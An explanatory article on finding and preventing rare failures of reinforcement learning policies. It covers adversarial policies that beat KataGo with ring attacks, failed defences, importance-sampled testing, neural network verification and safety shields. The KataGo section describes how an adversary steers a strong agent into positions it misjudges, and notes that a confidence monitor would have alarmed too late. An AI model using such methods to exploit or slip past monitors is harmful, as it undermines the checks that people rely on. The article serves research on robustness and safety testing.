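In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this kind, growing with T², for policies that copy an expert. The expert seldom leaves the path, so the copy sees few examples of how to get back to it. A reinforcement learning agent is better off, because it makes its own mistakes in training and can learn to recover from them. But as it improves, it makes fewer mistakes and gets less of this practice, just as a robot that has learned to avoid the stairs stops collecting data on falls.

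Successive errors can also share a cause. If the network evaluates a situation incorrectly, it may repeat the error at every step while the danger grows. This happened in the game of Go, where researchers have studied it in unusual detail.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network outputs likely moves and an estimated probability of winning. A search then plays out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move.

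Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player. They trained against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own side's moves. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could only query the network, not read its weights.

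The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It won because KataGo passed too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, an area with enemy stones in it doesn't count as territory, even if those stones could never survive. KataGo passed with a few such stones still on the board and lost on points. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

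So they trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

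Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily. It does well against KataGo only because it steers the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

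For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. A monitor triggered by low confidence would therefore have raised the alarm too late.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo and beyond one exact sequence of moves. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

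In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, KataGo's creator explains why the program has trouble with rings, which are groups that loop back on themselves. Some rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups fail for rings. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. An apparent eye is usually false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of its four diagonal corners. On a ring, however, two such "false" eyes can keep the group alive. Wu thinks that rings are so rare in KataGo's self-play games that the network never learned these exceptions. People also find the exceptions confusing at first, but they usually understand once somebody explains them.

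### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and the target was a known weakness that humans can describe.

Wu had already added the simplest defence to KataGo's main training run. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-written positions with rings. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary when Tseng and colleagues tested them. But after further training against these networks, that adversary found new versions of the ring. Another adversary found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids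 this. Even without that rule, it would gain nothing by giving the stones away. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. After Wu added examples of these attacks to the training too, another adversary won with a larger, oblong ring.

For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but not the one trained against it afterwards. To a human, the attacks look like small variations on the same idea, with different stones inside the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each variation without learning what they have in common.

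They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer of such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network might evaluate a group piece by piece and fail to recognise the ring as a whole. They trained a new program from scratch on a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

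| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
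| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost always lost once the program searched 4,096 positions per move, while the original KataGo lost almost every game at that setting. But that adversary needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it attacked, and the last adversary of the series needed 26%. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the supply of new attacks limited the training.

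Since convolution isn't the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots, so it has little incentive to build a ring or to punish one. This fits Wu's account of the missing data, though neither explains why the network hasn't learned the general idea from so many added examples.

Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. Both networks had learned from human games, and the attacks predated the mixed network, so the result doesn't show how that network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. In the Go Magic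 interview, Wu reports that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still calls the underlying research problem "unsolved", because there are too many possible combinations of ring, eyes and neighbouring groups to cover by adding examples.

KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that it plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. These improvements are in ordinary games and don't show that the ring attack has stopped working, since the 2024 vision transformer was still vulnerable to it. None of these sources reports a defence that withstood a newly trained adversary at every level of search.

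### Do adversaries show what happens by accident?

Unlike ordinary opponents, an adversary looks for the states in which a policy fails. Suppose a ring arises by chance in one game in 100,000, and KataGo loses nine out of ten of those games. Ordinary players would then beat it this way about once in 110,000 games, while an adversary that can always produce a ring would win 90% of the time. The adversary's success rate measures how often KataGo loses once a ring has formed, but not how often rings form in ordinary play.

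KataGo's history supports this objection. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before them. Finding the ring attack took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. If rings often decided ordinary games, somebody would probably have noticed earlier.

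The less precise an attack has to be, the more likely the same failure is to happen by accident. The attack on Pong changed thousands of pixels in exactly the right directions, which random noise would practically never do. The ring attack works with many shapes and sizes of ring, and a person can carry it out by hand against a program they have never examined, so such a position could arise by chance, though it seldom does. The noise that crippled HalfCheetah was random, so that failure required no precision.

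The rate of accidents also depends on the surroundings. In Go, both players normally try to play well, which keeps most games away from strange positions. A robot has no such protection. In a new building or with a broken sensor, it could enter states every day that it never encountered in training. A once-rare failure would then become routine, even though the policy hadn't changed.

There is plenty of direct evidence that strong policies fail without an adversary, but little of it measures how often. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), it often mishandled ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn early. A ladder is simple to follow but long, and a single distant stone can reverse its outcome. Jane Street's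 *Updates and a New Run*, an older post about KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of superhuman programs "even in ordinary games". According to the post, earlier programs failed almost completely on one famous Go problem because of its strange shapes and the precision it requires.

For robots, the best figures are failure rates measured under ordinary conditions with no opponent, as in the tests of the simulated humanoid and the navigation robot. These rates include every cause of failure that the test conditions could trigger, from a misread input to compounding errors.

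## How can rare failures be found before deployment?

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to run the policy many times under the conditions it will meet and count the failures. If the failure rate *p* is small, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* episodes is about e^(−*pn*), which drops below 5% once *pn* exceeds about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* episodes can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, after 100 episodes without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

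For the car company that tolerates at most one at-fault crash per 100 million miles, this means driving about 300 million miles without a crash. A hundred test cars averaging 30 miles per hour day and night would take more than 11 years. A single crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count starts again.

Testers can run more episodes in a simulator than in the real world, but often still too few to find rare failures. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid fall at least once, which is more episodes than it took to train the agent.

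### Testing where failure is likely

Uesato and colleagues start their test episodes from conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. A second network, the failure predictor, estimates the probability of failure from a given starting condition, which is a standing pose for the humanoid and a track shape for the racing car. Making a prediction takes far less computation than running an episode, so for each test of the humanoid, the program draws 10,000 random poses and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

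Training the predictor is the hard part because the fully trained humanoid rarely falls. Uesato and colleagues trained it on episodes logged while the agent was still learning and fell more often, so they didn't need to run new ones. They left out the earliest episodes and gave the predictor, as inputs, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore.

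Five agents were tested on each task. The table gives the median expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range in brackets.

| Choice of starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid, the search time dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen in training. Finding a fall this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one agent none of the old poses produced a fall. An agent can learn to cope with the poses it fell from and still fall from others.

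### Estimating the failure rate

Tests that concentrate on risky starting conditions overestimate how often the policy fails. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starting conditions that the tests over-represent.

Suppose 1% of starting poses are awkward, and the humanoid falls from one in 1,000 of these but never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who runs 10,000 episodes and starts half of them from awkward poses will see about five falls. Awkward poses are 50 times as common in the tests as in use, so each fall counts as 1/50. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 1/50 ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. With random starts, 10,000 episodes would most likely show no falls.

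In general, the estimate is

P̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *W*ₜ*C*ₜ, with *W*ₜ = *p*(*x*ₜ)/*q*(*x*ₜ),

where *C*ₜ is 1 if test *t* fails and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the probability of start *x* in use, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests. The average of this estimate over many repetitions equals the true rate, provided that the tests can include every start from which the agent might fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) times the square root of the true failure probability from *x*. In practice they substitute the predicted probability.

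The weighted method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. Measuring the rate takes many more episodes than finding one failure, because the tests have to cover all the ways the agent fails.

The method also helps to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 versions had not failed once, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. In much longer tests, all but two of the 50 versions failed. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. The last version saved was not the most reliable.

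### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

This approach assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. The predictor has to be roughly right about which starting conditions are riskier, but it can misjudge how often the final agent fails, since multiplying every predicted risk by the same factor changes neither the ranking of the starting conditions nor the weighted estimate.

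If early versions of a delivery robot mostly bumped into chairs, but the finished robot fails only at glass doors, the predictor will send most of the tests to rooms full of chairs, where nothing goes wrong. The search may take longer than random testing, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Occasionally a test near a glass door does fail, and its very large weight makes the estimate far too high. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the search only once can't rely on the result.

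Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside and relying on them if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when failures are so rare that the random tests find none.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly checked the assumption by running a finished simulated parking agent on 4,547 situations from its training log. The outcome changed in 91 of them (2%), which is a large share given that only 2.6% of the logged outcomes were failures. The finished agent passed in 71 situations that the log recorded as failures, about 60% of all the recorded failures. It failed in 20 that the log recorded as passes, about 30% of its own failures. The other 70% were in situations where an earlier version had also failed. The assumption was therefore mostly right for this agent, but a tester who relied on it completely would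 have missed some failures.

### Newer ways to search

A search for the highest predicted risk can keep finding the same failure. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) look for situations that are both risky and unlike those already chosen. They group failures by what the agent did and count the groups. By this count, their method found up to 83% more distinct failures of a simulated self-driving car than an earlier tool that considered only risk, and up to 40% more for a parking agent.

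Earlier failure predictors learned only from each episode's starting situation and whether it ended in failure. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, also uses the record of every step to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, including what the agent will do. The world model predicts several episodes from each candidate start, and DreamTest scores the start by how likely those episodes are to end in failure. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version of DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative in parking, 22% more for a humanoid and 79% more in driving.

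In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained their predictor on runs of the current policy, so they didn't have to rely on weaker agents. This is feasible if failures aren't too rare. Their simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 runs on bumpy ground. They used the predictor to choose the bumps as the robot walked and estimated the failure rate from about 120,000 weighted runs. Each run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so a few runs can have very large weights.

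They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Physical trials are slow, so they ran only 50, and the weights were so unequal that these were about as informative as 12 equally weighted trials. They estimated a failure rate of 11% before further training, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. This estimate is useful for a task that fails this often, but 50 trials could not establish a rate of one in a million.

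Reserving a fixed share of tests for ordinary conditions limits the weights, so a single surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture with bounded weights to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the failure rate. But failures that the predictor doesn't anticipate are still just as rare in the ordinary tests. The same problem affects estimates of how often language models give rare harmful answers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a model altered to fail more often, and notes that reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

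### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can use formal verification instead of running more episodes. They specify a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program called a solver determines whether any of those inputs leads to an unsafe output.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle straight ahead. The input set contains every sensor reading within a small margin of noise around this situation, and the output is unsafe if "forward" gets the highest score. If the solver finds a reading in the set that would make the robot drive at the obstacle, it returns that reading as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the robot will not choose "forward" for any of the infinitely many readings in the set.

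Many policy networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But *k* units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and the problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Fast solvers first calculate bounds on a network's output. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, and any output above 1.5 is unsafe. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the network safe. The solver then splits the input range in half. For *x* up to 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. (The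 true output is always 1.) Larger networks can need an enormous number of splits.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that random testing can miss unsafe inputs. They trained more than 250 agents to steer past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the solver found unsafe inputs for all of them. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on every input.

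A counterexample may describe an accident that will never happen, because the solver considers every input in the set, including readings that no real room would produce. But the same five policies did collide in a separate measurement, at rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are shares of episodes, each policy had a better than even chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision.

### How much of the input space is unsafe?

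A solver returns the same result for a policy with one tiny unsafe region as for a policy that is unsafe almost everywhere. Some methods therefore measure the share of the input region that leads to unsafe outputs. Computing this share exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one identified about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

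Corsi and colleagues use an approximate method that samples inputs from a region and provisionally counts the region as safe if no sample is unsafe. If any sample is unsafe, the method either splits the region and repeats the process or counts the whole region as unsafe. Sampling can miss a small unsafe pocket, so they then run an exact solver on the regions that appeared safe.

The unsafe share of inputs can be large even for policies that did well in training. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average shares of about 1% for navigation policies with memory on a 4-by-4 grid and about 13% on an 8-by-8 grid. The share was below 1% on a 16-by-16 grid, so a larger task doesn't always have a larger unsafe share. These shares are not failure rates, because a robot might encounter the unsafe 1% of its inputs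 every day or never.

### How large a network can a solver handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives the most recent comparison of solvers. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The best solver settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

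The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network classifies images, and in some of its problems only one pixel can vary. The same solver, with up to 1,000 seconds per problem, ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems on six other image classifiers, and on 14% for the worst network. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers because larger ones are difficult to verify.

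Many control policies are small by these standards. The policy for He and colleagues' four-legged robot has about 190,000 parameters and 48 inputs. For such policies, the harder problem is often that most solvers check only one decision at a time. A robot may correctly turn left in front of an obstacle and still get stuck in a corner a few steps later, where every action leads to a collision. To rule this out, the solver needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and must track every state they could reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that the approximations become looser with each step, so proofs over long episodes are seldom practical. Some Atari games are an exception, because researchers can use the emulator to explore everything an agent might do.

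### After a failure turns up

Neither testing nor verification repairs the policy. Engineers can train it further on the failures they have found, but as with KataGo's rings, it may learn those cases without learning what they have in common. To reduce failures, He and colleagues trained a second policy with extra practice in risky situations and switched to it whenever the predicted risk was high. The robot's failure rate fell from one in 2,800 runs to one in 6,800, which is still far too high for a failure that could injure someone. Corsi and colleagues leave the policy as it is and use the map of its unsafe regions to decide where a shield has to check its actions.

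## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield needs only a list, for each state, of the actions after which the agent can still avoid every violation. It doesn't have to predict what the network will do. In the classical method, a program computes these lists in advance for all the states in the safety model, and the shield looks up the current state at each step.

### A robot that has to brake in time

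Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor towards a wall. It is *d* cells from the wall and its speed is *v* cells per step, with a maximum of 4. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes *v* by −1, 0 or +1, and then it moves forward by the new *v*. It can't reverse, and it crashes if the distance reaches 0.

At a distance of 4 and a speed of 3, written (4, 3), accelerating sends the robot into the wall. Holding its speed takes it to (1, 3), one cell short of the wall. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow this move because the robot hasn't crashed yet. But from (1, 3) even braking moves the robot two cells, so a crash is certain. Braking at (4, 3) leads to (2, 2), then to (1, 1), and then to a stop one cell from the wall.

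A robot that brakes at every step covers

(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2

cells before it stops. No other sequence of actions does better, because holding or accelerating uses up more distance and leaves the robot faster. So (*d*, *v*) is safe exactly when *d* > *v*(*v* − 1)/2. Speed 3 needs at least 4 cells and speed 4 needs at least 7.

Whether a state is safe can depend on speed as well as position. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but lethal at high speed.

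### From a written rule to a game

Most systems have no such simple formula, so a program has to find the safe states from the specification and the safety model. Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The robot's rule is G(*d* > 0). For the water tank, one of the rules that Alshiekh and colleagues use is

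G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

If the valve is closed now and open one second later, it must also be open in the two seconds after that, which makes three seconds in all.

A standard algorithm translates such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads what happens at each step and enters an error state when something breaks the rule. The robot's automaton needs only one state besides the error state, because its rule depends only on whether *d* is above 0 now. The tank's automaton needs six, to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds.

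Next, the program combines the automaton with the safety model by pairing their states. The tank's model divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre, which gives 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add two more states, one for errors and one for observations that the model rules out, which makes 602. They count the game as won if it reaches the second of these, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

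The final step is to treat the environment as an opponent in a safety game. The agent chooses an action, the environment then chooses any outcome the model allows, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. In the drone example of Koenighofer and colleagues, the game discards the probabilities of where the wind may carry the drone and lets the opponent choose among those places. A strategy that wins this game keeps the drone safe in any wind the model covers. In one demonstration, Koenighofer and colleagues assume that a second drone is actively trying to collide with the first, so the shield's guarantee holds however the second drone actually flies.

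### Working backwards from the crash

To solve the game, the program builds up a set *L* of lost states. It starts with the unsafe states, where the violation has already happened. Then it adds every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in *L*. From such a state, the environment can always force the agent into *L*. The program repeats this step until it finds nothing more to add, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. In symbols, if *U* is the set of unsafe states and T(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible next states after action *a* in state *s*, then

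L₀ = *U*,
Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ∪ {*s* : for every action *a*, T(*s*, *a*) contains a state in Lᵢ}.

For the robot, all states with *d* ≤ 0 are unsafe. The program then adds the following states.

| Round | States added |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 3), (4, 4), (5, 4) |
| 3 | (6, 4) |
| 4 | None |

The ten added states are the dangerous ones, and they match the formula, with one at speed 2, three at speed 3 and six at speed 4. The state (6, 4) is added last because a robot that brakes there takes three steps to crash. If the corridor is 20 cells long, there are 100 states in which the robot hasn't crashed. Ten of these are the dangerous states, and the other 90 are safe and form the winning region.

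Cano and colleagues describe a faster method than scanning every state again in each round. It starts with a list of actions for each state. Whenever a state turns out to be lost, the program goes back to the states before it and deletes the actions that could lead to it. If this empties a state's list, that state is lost too, and the program continues from there. It handles each transition only once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the running time as O(*m*) for a graph with *m* transitions.

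When the program finishes, the remaining lists are the shield. For the robot they are as follows, with a dash for the dangerous states.

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | Brake | – | – | – |
| 2–3 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold | Brake | – | – |
| 4–6 | Hold, accelerate | Any | Brake, hold | Brake | – |
| 7–10 | Hold, accelerate | Any | Any | Brake, hold | Brake |
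| 11 or more | Hold, accelerate | Any | Any | Any | Brake, hold |

The same procedure gives the water tank's limits. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It also blocks closing an open valve when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, because the valve would have to stay closed for three seconds and up to 3 litres could flow out in that time. Running dry is possible in the model but not certain, since the outflow could be zero. Computing this shield took less than a second.

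A table with one entry per state can become very large, but neighbouring states often have the same list of allowed actions. The robot's whole table reduces to the rule that a new speed *w* is allowed only if *d* > *w*(*w* + 1)/2. The software tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) looks for such regularities automatically and stores the shield as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses decision trees to explain to people why a shield allows some actions and not others, and its trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

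### A slippery floor

So far, each of the robot's actions has had a single outcome, leaving the opponent nothing to choose. Now suppose the floor is slippery, so the robot may slide one extra cell whenever it moves but not when it stands still.

At (5, 3), the robot brakes and should move two cells, but the floor makes it three, which leaves it at (2, 2). It brakes again and should move one cell, but the floor makes it two, and the robot hits the wall. From (6, 3), the same two slips take it to (3, 2) and then to (1, 1), where it can stop. So speed 3 now needs a distance of at least 6, and (4, 3), where braking used to be enough, has become dangerous. In general, a braking robot makes *v* − 1 moves before it stops and each can cost one extra cell, so the condition for safety becomes

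*d* > *v*(*v* − 1)/2 + (*v* − 1).

A crash from (5, 3) takes two slips in a row. If each move has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip, the chance of two in a row is one in a million. The game doesn't take probabilities into account, so (5, 3) counts as lost, just like (1, 3), where a crash is certain. Probabilistic shields, which allow some risk, need a different calculation.

If the floor could also move a robot that was standing still, the opponent could push it into the wall from anywhere in the corridor, one cell at a time. Every state would be dangerous, so no shield could enforce the rule. Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

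### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent the list before it chooses an action, while a post-shield corrects its choice afterwards. Both use the same lists and keep the robot safe, but the robot can behave differently under each.

Suppose the robot is at (5, 2) on the dry floor, and its policy accelerates with probability 0.6, holds with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. The table allows braking and holding. With a pre-shield, the agent rules out accelerating and scales up the other two probabilities, so it holds 75% of the time and brakes 25% of the time. With a post-shield, the result depends on the replacement:

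| Arrangement | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | 75% | 25% |
| Post-shield that replaces blocked actions with braking | 30% | 70% |
| Post-shield that uses the policy's next most probable action | 90% | 10% |

A pre-shield leaves the choice of action to the agent, but the agent's algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including a finished policy that won't be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The two types can also affect training differently.

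The designer of a post-shield has to choose the replacement action carefully. Braking is a good default for the robot, because it is on the list in every safe state where the robot is moving. The water tank has no such default, because closing the valve could let a nearly empty tank run dry and opening it could make a nearly full one overflow, so the replacement has to depend on the state. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and picks another action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe.

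Shields for hardware have a further difficulty, because the controller gets no feedback about corrections. Suppose the farm road has a green light and Bloem and colleagues' traffic-light controller wrongly outputs green for both roads. The shield can output red for both or leave only the farm road green, but it can't determine which of these the controller should have produced, and that affects which outputs are legal next. It therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Bloem and colleagues also let the shield deviate from the controller's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps after an error, unless a second error occurs in that time. A reinforcement learning agent usually observes the state that the corrected action led to, so it can choose its next action based on that state.

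### Two guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have correctness and minimum interference, the two properties that Bloem and colleagues required for circuits. For these shields, correctness also requires that the agent always has at least one action available, and minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could make a violation impossible to prevent.

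The proof of correctness goes one step at a time. Suppose the robot is in a safe state. Its list contains at least one action, since the program would otherwise have counted the state as lost. Every action on the list leads to a safe state whatever the floor does, because the program deleted all the actions that could lead to a lost one. The next state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies there. Since no safe state is a crash, a robot that starts in a safe state never crashes.

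The proof doesn't depend on the policy. The policy could be untrained, choose actions at random, or accelerate at (4, 3) because somebody has tampered with its camera image. The shield would still make the robot brake, as long as the shield got the correct distance and speed from another source. Episode length matters when a solver verifies a network, but it doesn't matter here because the network isn't part of the proof.

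To show minimum interference, suppose the shield blocks an action in a safe state. Some possible outcome of that action is then in *L*, where the environment can force a violation in a finite number of steps, whatever the agent or any other shield does. Alshiekh and colleagues make this precise by constructing an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, in which each outcome the model allows has a probability above zero. If the agent took the action in that environment, there would be some chance of a violation that no later action could prevent. Any shield that allowed the action would therefore be incorrect for at least one environment that the model permits. The shield is thus the least restrictive one possible, like the supervisors of Ramadge and Wonham.

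"Minimum" is relative to the model. If the model includes slipping but the floor is dry, the shield will block many harmless actions. The minimum also applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't guarantee a smooth ride or the fewest interventions overall. At (7, 2) on the dry floor, the shield lets the robot accelerate to (4, 3), where its only remaining option is to brake. A more cautious shield would have blocked that acceleration, even though the robot could still avoid a crash afterward.

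If the model is wrong, the robot can also end up in a dangerous state, where the shield's list of allowed actions is empty. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* then allows the least risky actions available, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why the safety model can be small

Suppose the robot also has ten parcels to deliver along the corridor. To plan its deliveries, it has to track which parcels remain, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. With 100 combinations of position and speed, that makes 102,400 states. But the parcels don't affect how the robot brakes or what counts as a crash, so the shield still needs only the original 100 states.

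A shield's model can be much smaller if it leaves out details that don't affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes shields for the video game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may or may not still be there. Safety depends only on the positions of the player and the ghosts and on whose turn it is, which leaves about 10¹² states. These shields allow some risk, but leaving out the dots would shrink the model just as much for a shield that allowed none.

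The shield can also work without most of the information the policy uses. In the video game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent controls a submarine using images of the screen. Their shield makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out, and stops it from surfacing if it has plenty of oxygen but hasn't collected any divers. The shield needs only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which it reads from the simulator. For a simulated car, the shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall, and that shield took two seconds to compute.

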